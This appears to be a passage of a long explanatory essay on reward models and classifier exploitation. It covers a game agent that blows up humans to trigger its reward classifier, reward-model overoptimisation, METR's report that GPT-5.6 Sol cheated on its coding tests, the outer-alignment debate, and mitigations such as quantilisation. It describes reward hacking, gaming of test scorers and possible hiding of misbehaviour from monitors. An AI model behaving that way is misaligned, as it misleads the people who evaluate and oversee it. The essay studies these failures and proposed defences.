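A person played the game well several times, and the researcher marked each rescue in the recordings. A classifier learned to recognise rescues from the ten frames before and the ten frames after each one. On recordings not used in training, its accuracy was close to perfect, and it caught every rescue.

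The classifier had mostly learned to detect the yellow score bar expanding, a much simpler pattern than a figure walking off the screen. The researcher discovered this by testing it on artificial frames. The classifier seldom reacted when a figure left the screen but the bar stayed still, and it reacted far more often when the bar grew without a rescue. In the recordings the two always happened together, so no test on recordings could have revealed the difference.

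The researcher then trained an agent to maximise the classifier's score. When the agent caused an explosion, the frowning face meant to warn human players against explosions put yellow across the score bar, and the classifier responded to this more strongly than to a real rescue. The face triggered the classifier in every training run, and the explosion itself also did so in some. The agent therefore learned to press the explode key repeatedly and blew up the humans one after another, which was much easier than saving them.

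This is the same problem as in the tank story from *Magical Categories*, except that here an agent was trained to maximize the classifier's output, and it quickly found the situations in which the classifier was most wrong.

#### Detecting and correcting the error

The researcher next asked whether a simple agent could notice the mistake without help. The first step was to compare images that scored highly in the human recordings with images that scored highly for the trained agent. The researcher collected about 400 of each kind from levels 0 to 9 of the game and about 400 of each from levels 10 to 19, then trained a second classifier to tell the groups apart. This classifier separated the human recordings from the agent's explosions within its first pass through the data, but took longer to separate the earlier levels from the later ones. The agent's successes therefore differed more from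 the person's than the earlier levels differed from the later ones.

Such a difference doesn't prove an exploit, since the agent might have found a clever new way to save people. At this point it could show both sets of images to a person and ask whether they were real successes. The researcher wanted to see how far it could get alone, and continued as follows:

1. The agent trains a new reward classifier on the original recordings and adds its own high-scoring moments as examples of low reward. The result is the reward it should follow if the old one was wrong.
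2. It trains a new policy on this corrected reward. In the experiment, that policy hammered the drill key.
3. It compares the new policy's high-scoring moments with those in the recordings. This time the second classifier couldn't easily tell them apart.

The agent now has an old reward that leads to behaviour unlike anything in the recordings, and a corrected one that leads to familiar behaviour. It still can't be certain which is right, so the researcher tried several cautious combinations. One kind takes the lower of the two rewards, either in each state or over a whole episode. Another divides each reward by the average total achieved by the best policy for that reward, then adds the results, so that neither dominates just because its values are larger.

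An example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters. On this common scale, exploding everyone earns 1 from the old reward and 0 from the corrected one. Drilling earns 0.4 from the old reward, because rescues still move the bar, and 1 from the corrected one.

| Combination | Exploding | Drilling | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the two | 0 | 0.4 | Nearly all humans saved |
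| Sum, corrected reward counts double | 1 | 2.4 | Almost as good |
| Plain sum | 1 | 1.4 | In between, with unstable training |
| Sum, old reward counts double | 2 | 1.8 | Disastrous |

The corrected reward alone also saved nearly everyone. Taking the lower of the two rewards worked because the explosion scored well on only one of them, so its high score there had no effect.

The same caution would rule out good behaviour in some other settings. If a household robot had learned from recordings of tea and conversation, and then discovered that the woman loved playing cards, her delight at cards would also look unlike the recordings. The procedure would relabel it as a failure, and a robot using the cautious combination would keep serving tea. In the Humans game, the unfamiliar behaviour really was wrong, but the agent had no way of knowing that. The researcher presents the game only as an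 illustration, and hopes for better ways of extending a learned concept to new situations.

#### Behaviour without the concept

A commenter copied the researcher's code and tested whether the corrected classifier had learned what a rescue was. The test used artificial frames, some in which the bar grew without a rescue and others in which a figure escaped while the bar stayed frozen. The results come from one person, and nobody has reviewed them.

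The relabelled explosions hardly changed what the classifier detected. The agent had stopped blowing people up, but its reward still came from the bar. The classifier's response to a growing bar without a rescue went from 0.578 to 0.597, when it should have been near 0, and its response to a rescue with a frozen bar stayed near 0, when it should have been high. The commenter found the same thing with different numbers of relabelled frames, up to the 720 in the original experiment.

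The commenter's explanation is that the relabelled frames all came from the agent's own play, and no one can save a figure in the game without moving the bar. The classifier can therefore learn from frames of play that a frowning face is not a success, but it can't learn from them to tell a rescue from the movement of the bar.

Another kind of example did separate the rescue from the growing bar. The commenter redrew frames of real rescues with the bar frozen and labelled them as successes. As few as 40 of these raised the response to such rescues above 0. The response to a growing bar without a rescue also fell, from 0.516 to 0.191, although the commenter had labelled no frames of that kind as failures. Both tests used levels that the classifier had not trained on. The starting values of 0.578 and 0.516 suggest that results vary somewhat between training runs. The rise to 0.597 may therefore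 be noise, but the fall to 0.191 is much larger than that variation.

If the explanation is right, it applies to VICE as well, because VICE also takes its examples of failure from states the robot has visited. VICE can lower the score of each exploit the robot finds, which may be enough in a small workspace with regular resets. But the classifier can still rely on anything that accompanied every success during training, and the robot may later reach a place where one occurs without the other. The redrawn frames avoid this problem, but the commenter could make them only because the researcher had already found out that the classifier relied on the bar.

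## Reward models for language models and the outer alignment problem

The robots and game agents in these experiments each had one small task. Companies that build chatbots use the same method on a far larger scale. They use a reward model's score to train a language model, a network that writes text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. The reward model corresponds to the happiness classifier, and the language model to the robot.

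### From comparisons to a scale

Few people can mark an answer out of ten and mean the same thing by a seven the next day. Engineers therefore usually show them two answers to the same question and ask which is better, much as OpenAI's evaluators chose between two clips of a simulated figure. To turn these choices into numbers, engineers assume that each answer a has a reward r(a), and that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

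This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. If two answers have equal rewards, people choose each half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, people choose the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 99% for a gap of 4.6. The training error for one comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The error is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below.

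A reward model therefore classifies pairs of answers, and its log-odds that answer a is better than answer b are r(a) − r(b). Engineers then use r(a) alone as the reward, which, unlike the happiness classifier's probability, has no upper limit.

The comparisons leave the zero point of the reward scale undetermined. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer doesn't change the predicted choices. Because people compare answers to the same question, the zero point can also differ from question to question. This is harmless for a chatbot, which only has to choose among answers to the question it was asked.

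The unit of the scale is more troublesome, because it reflects how consistently people choose rather than how much they care. Suppose that 99 out of 100 raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and that 99 out of 100 prefer an answer recommending a safe dose of a medicine to one recommending a dangerous dose. Both gaps in score are 4.6. If such gaps add up, an answer with the dangerous dose and perfect spelling would outscore a safe answer with two spelling mistakes.

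*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the difference in rewards in the formula by β, a number that measures how noisy the raters are. Doubling both β and every reward gives the same probabilities, so comparisons can't distinguish strong preferences from careful raters. If raters never disagree or make mistakes, the comparisons don't set a unit for reward at all, because a larger gap always fits their choices slightly better.

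### The penalty for moving away

Once engineers have a reward model, they train the language model to get high scores from it without moving too far from where it started. If π₀ is the original model, π the new one, x a question and y an answer, they look for the π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π‖π₀)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler penalty that Kwa and colleagues analysed, and λ sets its weight. The best possible policy has a simple form:

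π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ)

Suppose the original model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. The new model gives the flattering answer 45% of the time if λ is 1, and 99.7% of the time if λ is 0.25.

This has the same form as a generator steered by a face classifier, with the original language model as the generator. The critic on LessWrong thought an AGI might plan by steered sampling, and a chatbot trained this way is fairly close to that. But the example shows that steering turns into maximising as λ shrinks. Engineers choose λ, and a reward model that looks safe at one value may not be safe at another.

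### The programme of 2018

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) proposed reward modelling as a general approach to making agents do what their users intend. The approach aims to separate what an agent should achieve from how it achieves it. A reward model learns the goal from the user, and the agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The two are trained at the same time so that the user can correct the reward model as the agent changes.

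The programme assumes that a network can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, as networks had already learned other fuzzy categories, such as what distinguishes cats from dogs in photographs. It also assumes that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this to a well-known problem in computer science, finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once. Known methods can take an enormous amount of time to find such a trip, but checking a proposed one is quick.

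Leike and colleagues also argue briefly that a correct reward function exists. If there are any histories in which an agent behaves as its user wants, a function that rewards only those histories will make good behaviour optimal. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that a network could represent the function or learn it from a reasonable amount of feedback. Yudkowsky's argument in *Magical Categories* was about learning, so showing that the function exists doesn't address it.

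For tasks that people can't judge unaided, Leike and colleagues propose **recursive reward modelling**. The user trains a first agent, A₁, on tasks simple enough to judge. At each later step k, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user judge the work of agent Aₖ. In one example, the user wants an agent that writes fantasy novels but can't read every draft. Assistants help the user judge the novel by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. Each assistant's task is easier than writing the novel, so the user can train it by ordinary reward modelling.

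The scheme fails if the user forgets to have some aspect of the work assessed, because the new agent may then push that aspect in any direction. It is also an open question whether small mistakes in one agent become larger mistakes in the next. Leike and colleagues hoped that agents could look for each other's errors, but described their programme as research still to be done, without claiming that it would succeed.

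Leike and colleagues already had an example of what could go wrong from an experiment on Atari games, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's reward from the model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. Continued feedback helps because the user can correct exploits as the agent finds them. Leike and colleagues thought better reward models could in principle prevent such exploits, but said that whether they would do so in practice was one of the biggest open questions.

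### How far the score can rise before quality falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, always preferring the answer it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against a smaller model's score and scored the results with the gold model.

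They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the original. With R as the gold model's score, counted from 0 at the start, two curves fitted the results well:

best of n answers: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods. α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

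Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000. Such a search moves the model surprisingly little, because its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If the gold score peaked at 1,000 answers, the curve implies that losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion answers. Optimization did much more damage in the earlier example of the household robot, where a search through 10 million plans almost always ended with an exploit. However, reinforcement learning can take a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n.

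Larger reward models gave better results. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit all sizes with the same α, so the benefit came from a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a substantial difference, but training on the same ones four times made none.

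A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, presumably because it was better to begin with. But both reached their peak at almost the same distance, and the gap between the two scores was almost the same for each model. So more capable models didn't exploit the reward model faster, at least within this range of sizes.

The KL penalty made the language model stop earlier on the same curve, but it didn't improve the gold score at any given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

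If the small models' errors had been only independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising. It fell, so at least one of the worse Goodhart effects must have contributed. But the experiment measures quality by the gold model's score, so it can't detect answers that the gold model also overrates. People might have disliked the answers sooner than the curves suggest.

Engineers can also train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same kind of decline there, so the problem doesn't come from having a separate reward model. Quality was measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as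 length, but correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimisation.

#### The value of more comparisons

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues propose one in September 2026, based on a simple model. Suppose that the rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log m). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only a share p of those is relevant to any one question. A KL budget of K has a similar effect to choosing among e^K answers. Whichever limit is tighter applies, so

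gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If p is 1%, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.3 standard deviations and 300,000 allow at most 4.2, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit. The formula also suggests stopping optimisation when K is around log(1 + 2pM), since going much further gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues used a newer gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had each one choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, against 57% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The evidence that the gain rises very slowly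 with data is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model without training a new one. They name human preferences and real training as the next things to test. Their theory also treats the rewards of different answers as independent, whereas people hope that a reward model will generalize from one answer to others.

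### What a reward model inherits

Engineers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. They add an output that returns a single number and train the model on comparisons between responses. The reward model therefore starts with many concepts learned from text, but it also inherits the biases in those concepts.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based model trained by the same developer on the same comparisons gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

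Christian and colleagues then used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", and with communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Across 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, which counts against the simple explanation that each model favours certain words regardless of the question. The differences were of medium size by psychology's usual standards.

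The original language models showed the same leanings in the probabilities they gave to words. Those probabilities can even serve as a reward. If engineers had trained a model π from π₀ with the KL penalty, the reward they used must have been

r(x, y) = λ × log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a constant for each question

Christian and colleagues treated Llama as if it had been produced by training Gemma in this way, and calculated a weighted version of the reward this would have required. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of different sizes of the two models, and the gap generally widened as the models grew. They also trained their own reward models from both starting points, using the same comparisons, and found the difference surprisingly durable.

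This is a current example of the problem described in *Magical Categories*, in which the learner's inductive bias determines what the labels leave open. The people who made the comparisons didn't choose between love and freedom, and presumably neither did the developers when they picked a starting model. Neither answer is alarming, though, and one-word questions are an odd test of a system that mostly judges whole paragraphs.

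### When a capable model works on the scorer

Engineers can also get reward from sources other than models trained on comparisons. A language model can reason in writing about an answer before marking it, or work through a rubric (a list of criteria). For some tasks, a program can check the result, for instance by running tests on code. An automatic check does not favour flattery or particular words, but it measures only what its designers thought to check.

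In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) counts it as cheating if a model exploits faults in the test or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

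| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. If it had trusted the automatic score, its estimate of the model's time horizon would have been more than twenty times as long as under its usual rule.

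The result concerns a test score, not a learned reward model, and nobody was training GPT-5.6 Sol on that score at the time. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. The finding is still relevant to reward models because Gao and colleagues had assumed their language models were too weak to deliberately manipulate the scorer. That assumption was reasonable in 2022, but it isn't safe for a model that can examine how a task is scored and act on what it finds.

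METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse tendencies too. It would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to hide them. (METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its text, but says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

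### Whether a good judge solves outer alignment

The success of language models revived the argument over Hibbard's proposal in a new form. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) claimed that GPT-4 had made one part of the alignment problem look easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had said it was. He didn't claim that they had expected an AGI to misunderstand people, or that GPT-4 cared about human values.

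Barnett wrote about the problem of specifying a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 does answer ethical questions when asked, and its answers were usually sensible. Barnett expected that designers would soon be able to describe any outcome to such a model and get a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's. In principle, they could then connect that function to a maximiser. Getting an AI to care about the function would remain a separate problem.

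Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Soares about Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom to show that people had once thought the specification was hard. The broom floods the room because the objective Mickey gave it left out most of what he cared about. Soares's diagram of the problem had two arrows, one pointing to the choice of objective and one to the machinery that maximises it. Barnett also reread Bensinger's *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. In Barnett's reading, the genie cares very much about the utility function its programmers wrote, but not about what they meant by it.

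Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because designers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and nobody knows how to put anything there reliably. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which the machine might well use but which don't remove the obstacle to building it.

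Barnett replied that this missed his point, and another participant restated the disagreement. If values are complex, designers need a long and exact message to describe them to an AI, but with GPT-4 available, the message could be as short as an instruction to ask GPT-4 what is good. Barnett accepted this summary. An opponent objected that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing of the AI's plans, while a language model built into the AI could share its knowledge and keep up with its thinking.

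A more technical reply was that making human values easier to point to doesn't help much, because everything else becomes easier to point to as well. To use invented numbers, suppose that picking out "happy" within an AI's model of the world takes 40 bits and picking out "looks happy" takes 30. If training favours simpler goals in the usual way, the wrong goal is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. A better model might reduce these to 20 bits and 10, but the wrong goal would still be about 1,000 times as likely. Barnett's evidence concerns how easily people can get at the right concept, but the choice between goals depends on how simple that concept is compared with the alternatives.

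The reply most relevant to classifiers in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* came from Vojta Kovarik. He granted that current language models care about people's preferences in some sense, but questioned whether powerful AI would care about them robustly, including when designers greatly increase the amount of optimisation. A classifier can agree with people about every outcome they have seen and still misjudge the outcome that a strong search selects. Matching human judgement isn't enough, since human judges approved the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object.

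Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement, because Yudkowsky's older essays had presented the difficulty as capturing an ordinary person's judgements. That reading of the essays is plausible, but it doesn't settle what a maximiser would do with the judge. Barnett gave a better answer later, when he said he expected people to keep control of the process that evaluates an AI, because evaluation is easier than generation and people can use other AI systems as tools to help them. This is again the second assumption of Leike and colleagues. If it holds for tasks that people can't judge alone, the judge never has to evaluate the results of a strong search without help.

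Barnett has a good case on the historical question. *Magical Categories* called communicating category boundaries the real problem, and people can now communicate many such boundaries to a language model in a sentence. The case is weaker for going from using a model as a judge to using its judgments as an objective. Gao and colleagues found that a reward model's score diverges from quality under quite ordinary optimisation, though larger reward models did better. Looking back a year later, Barnett also wrote that language models usually do what their users mean. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is an exception, and it is hard to attribute to a failure to understand English.

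To make his case for outer alignment, Barnett would have to show that a language model's judgements stay accurate on the outcomes that a strong optimiser finds, using tasks where somebody can check the truth independently. Its accuracy on ordinary questions isn't enough to show this. His opponents, who say that understanding and caring are separate, need evidence of that separation inside language models, where it isn't obvious which parts of the network make predictions and which encode preferences. One participant pointed out that a reward model starts out as a pretrained language model and so should contain the knowledge in that model. Kovarik said he would become more optimistic if developers could make language models that keep to their rules whatever users say, without extra filters on inputs or outputs.

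### Turner's case against a robust objective

Barnett and his critics both assume that an AI will maximise some objective, which must therefore be safe to maximise. Turner, who argued that trained agents usually don't aim at their reward, thinks designing such an objective is unnecessary and perhaps impossible. On his account, a reward only has to strengthen good motives in the situations that occur during training, and its scores for other situations have no effect. The poster's score of 0.99 would then do no harm if the household robot came to care about the woman before it thought of hanging a poster.

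*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* also lowers the standard, by arguing that safety depends mostly on an AI's motives for rejecting harmful actions and much less on whether it wants the same long-term future as people do. These motives needn't resemble human ones, as long as they lead to safe behaviour on every dangerous input the AI actually meets. For example, an AI can refuse to deceive its user without having a correct theory of happiness. But the motives must still produce safe behaviour in situations that training may not have covered.

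Gao and colleagues' curves give Turner some support. An imperfect reward model improved the answers at first, and engineers who stopped at the peak had a better language model than they started with. They didn't need a score that was safe to maximise without limit. But quality later fell because training led the language models to exploit the reward model's errors, although they had no plan to deceive anyone. The frozen reward model in the Atari experiment failed in the same way. A reward therefore has to withstand at least the search that training carries out, even if it needn't withstand a superintelligence.

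Turner's view also shifts much of the difficulty to how motives form, since goal misgeneralisation can produce the wrong motives even from a faultless reward. He would have to show that a reward of known quality reliably produces the intended motives, and that they survive as the AI becomes more capable and keeps learning, while his critics would have to show that errors in realistic reward models affect the AI's motives and don't just lower the quality of some answers. Showing either requires a reliable way to identify a network's goals, which researchers still lack.

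## Proposals for making the step safer

Designers who can't build a perfect classifier might still use a flawed one more safely. They could limit how hard the household robot searches for a high score, so that it rarely finds the classifier's worst mistakes. Or they could improve the concept the classifier learns, by narrowing it or by training the classifier on exploits before the robot finds them.

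### Quantilisation

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, proposed an alternative to agents that always take the best-scoring plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of the problem, a stock-trading agent whose utility function counts only its winnings. The agent prefers a plan that crashes the market to one that wins slightly less.

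A **quantiliser** picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of plans. Its designers supply a trusted distribution, which is a way of generating plans that seldom does much harm, such as imitating a careful person. They also choose a fraction, q. The household robot would then follow these steps:

1. It generates a large number of plans from the trusted distribution, say 1,000,000.
2. It predicts and scores the outcome of each plan.
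3. It keeps the best-scoring fraction q, which is 100 plans if q is 1/10,000.
4. It carries out one of these at random.

Keeping only the top fraction q can multiply the probability of any plan by at most 1/q. If harm is never negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (expected harm of the trusted distribution) / q

The guarantee holds however wrong the classifier is. Suppose one in a billion of a careful person's plans would burn the house down. If a robot picks at random from the 1/10,000 of that person's plans that the classifier scores highest, the chance that it burns the house down is at most 1 in 100,000 per decision, even if the classifier gives fires its highest score.

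In the earlier example of the best of N plans, one plan in 10,000 was good, one in 1,000,000 was an exploit, and exploits outscored good plans. With a very large sample, a quantiliser would choose as follows:

| Fraction q | Good plan | Exploit | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1/1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1/10,000 | 99% | 1% | 0 |
| 1/100,000 | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

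Taking the best of N plans gives the same kind of guarantee, with N in place of 1/q, but the quantiliser chooses a good plan more often at the same level of risk. The best of 10,000 plans is an exploit 1% of the time and good only 63% of the time. The quantiliser with q = 1/10,000 also chooses an exploit 1% of the time, but it chooses a good plan in nearly all other cases.

A quantiliser also rules out the policy that Kwa and colleagues used to defeat the KL penalty. That policy raised the probability of an event from 10⁻¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000, making it ten trillion times as likely. A quantiliser with q = 1/10,000 can't make any event more than 10,000 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution.

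The designers still have to choose q, and they can't tell from the scores where good plans end and exploits begin. If one plan in 20,000 were an exploit, half of the robot's choices at q = 1/10,000 would be exploits. The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions, so a robot with a 1% chance of choosing an exploit each time has a 63% chance of choosing at least one in 100 decisions. If it builds a plan from ten successive choices and takes each from the better half of its options, the probability of a dangerous sequence can rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

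One critic on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, questioned the assumption that harm is never negative, which means that whatever the score leaves out can only make a plan worse. A careful person's plans may have hidden benefits, such as a habit of looking in on a neighbour, and selecting plans by score could remove them. The critic thought that the side effects of an AI with a fully general task could be enormously good or bad, and that in that case only plain imitation was safe in theory.

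Another critic observed that a quantiliser is about as powerful as a perfect optimiser whose strategy has to fit into log₂(1/q) bits, or about 13 bits when q is 1/10,000. He judged quantilisers a failure because MIRI had already considered restricting an AI's inputs and outputs and was dissatisfied with the idea. His comparison measures the amount of selection fairly, but it leaves out the trusted distribution, which is the source of the safety. Using 13 bits of selection to choose among things a careful person might do is less dangerous than using them to choose among all possible actions.

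Quantilisation is one attempt at what Arbital calls mild optimisation, in which an AI asked to paint one car pink paints it and stops. Arbital distinguishes this from accepting any plan that scores above a threshold, because one such plan could be for the AI to rewrite itself as a maximiser. A quantiliser might also choose that plan, but at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution proposes it.

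### Planning by guided sampling

The critic in the 2022 LessWrong discussion thought that an AGI could plan by steered sampling, but wasn't sure that anyone had tried it. Michael Janner and colleagues had built such a planner earlier that year. They trained a diffusion model on recorded behaviour to generate whole sequences of states and actions instead of images, and used a second network that estimated the return to steer it towards higher returns. The planner found routes through simulated mazes and stacked simulated blocks. Anurag Ajay and colleagues later did without the second network and had the diffusion model generate high-return behaviour directly.

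The formula for a steered face generator applies to plans too, with an exponent s for the strength of the guidance:

P(plan) ∝ p(plan) × p(good | plan)^s

Here p(good | plan) is the classifier's score. Suppose that in the best-of-N example, good plans score 0.9, exploits 0.99 and useless plans 0.01.

| Strength s | Good plan | Exploit | Useless plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 2 | 45% | 0.5% | 55% |
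| 4 | 98.5% | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 46% | 54% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 99.3% | practically 0 |

Guidance therefore has a useful range, as a quantiliser does, and a designer who looks only at the scores will want to exceed it. But the range can be wide. In this example, increasing the strength from 4 to 10 would do little damage, because exploits score only slightly higher than good plans and are much rarer.

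The critic argued for this kind of planning because neither the classifier nor the generator works well alone. A classifier learns only where a category's boundaries lie, and it doesn't contain enough information about realistic essays or images to produce a good one. A generator supplies that information, so the classifier only has to select among realistic candidates.

His opponent replied that the method gains safety by favouring typical outputs over good ones. It does well with faces because faces are common among images, but a new kind of plan is uncommon by definition. If the woman had a disease nobody had ever cured, a robot that sampled typical plans would bring her soup and drive her to appointments, but would hardly ever propose research towards a cure. He added that because an AI's predictions are imperfect, the sampler favours familiar plans even where an unfamiliar one would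 lead to a familiar outcome.

The critic answered that engineers would retrain the planning model on futures it had itself predicted, which would gradually teach it to do new things. He also noted that people plan for strange futures without much difficulty. Retraining addresses the loss of novelty but weakens the protection. Suppose that in each round the model learns to imitate the best-scoring tenth of its own plans. In the example, 99% of its plans are good after four rounds, but all of them are exploits after six, even though the selection in each round is not very strong. At each round, the engineers would need fresh evidence about which plans are really good.

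### Conservative concepts

A guided sampler keeps to typical plans, but its classifier still makes the same mistakes. Arbital suggests narrowing the concept with a **conservative concept boundary**, which is fairly simple and admits as few things as possible. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" fits these examples but also admits 1,000,001. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative, and "primes between 3 and 19" is more conservative still, since it adds only 7, 11 and 17 to the examples. A list of the four examples would be the narrowest, but it isn't simple and would be useless for recognising anything new.

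Arbital's main example is an AI that has seen 20 burritos. If it uses a conservative concept of a burrito, it makes a 21st much like the others, whereas with the simplest concept it might make a poisonous one unless the negative examples included a poisonous burrito. Similarly, a conservative concept of a smile might cover only smiles on human heads. This addresses Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody can label a molecular smiley face while the AI is too weak to make one, because a conservative concept excludes whatever nobody has labelled.

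For the household robot, a conservative concept defined over camera frames would make the poster problem worse. A poster showing a frame from the training data would match the concept perfectly, while the real woman in a new dress would not. Arbital's related idea of conservative planning is more useful. An AI that plans conservatively makes burritos by cooking them, as people do, and avoids nanotechnology unless the task requires it. It could also flag an unusual step and ask its user for permission. Hanging a picture in front of a camera would count as unusual, because nobody in the training recordings made the woman happy that way.

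These are research proposals, and Arbital reports no experiments. A commenter on the page pointed out that a conservative AI would be at a disadvantage against one without such limits, and wondered why designers wouldn't simply have the AI imitate how people make burritos. He also suggested that the AI could keep a range of hypotheses about what "burrito" means and make the thing most likely to be one. His opponent replied that if the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale, an AI that maximises this probability may keep removing traces of staleness until it has made something unlike any real burrito.

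The commenter thought that most of this could be left to the learner. If a good evaluator checks the results, an AI that knows what is definitely a burrito already has a reason to make one. He saw the disagreement as an empirical one about which problems learning can handle. His opponent worried about when that question would be answered. A small model might seem to learn a concept perfectly only because its test problems resembled its training problems, and its success would be little evidence of how a far more capable system would behave.

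### Several concepts from the same labels

A narrow concept is of little use if people meant a wider one. In the tank story, the photographs fitted both "tank" and "cloudy day", and an AI could notice this and ask which was meant. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, calls the general skill **concept extrapolation**. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes it as extending an AI's concepts sensibly when things change. For example, the AI might need to extend "mass" after learning about special relativity, or "hot dog" after seeing a new combination of sausage and bread.

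One way to do this is to learn several classifiers that agree on the labels and differ elsewhere. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a method called DivDis, which uses one network with two or more outputs, or heads. Every head learns to fit the labelled images. The network also receives unlabelled images from the new setting, and training pushes the heads to give unrelated answers on them. Training minimises

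label errors of all heads + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × penalty for lopsided answers

The mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would rely on the same feature. The last term stops a head from putting nearly all the new images in one category. After training, the algorithm finds the images on which the heads differ most, a person labels a few of them, and the algorithm keeps the head that classifies those most accurately.

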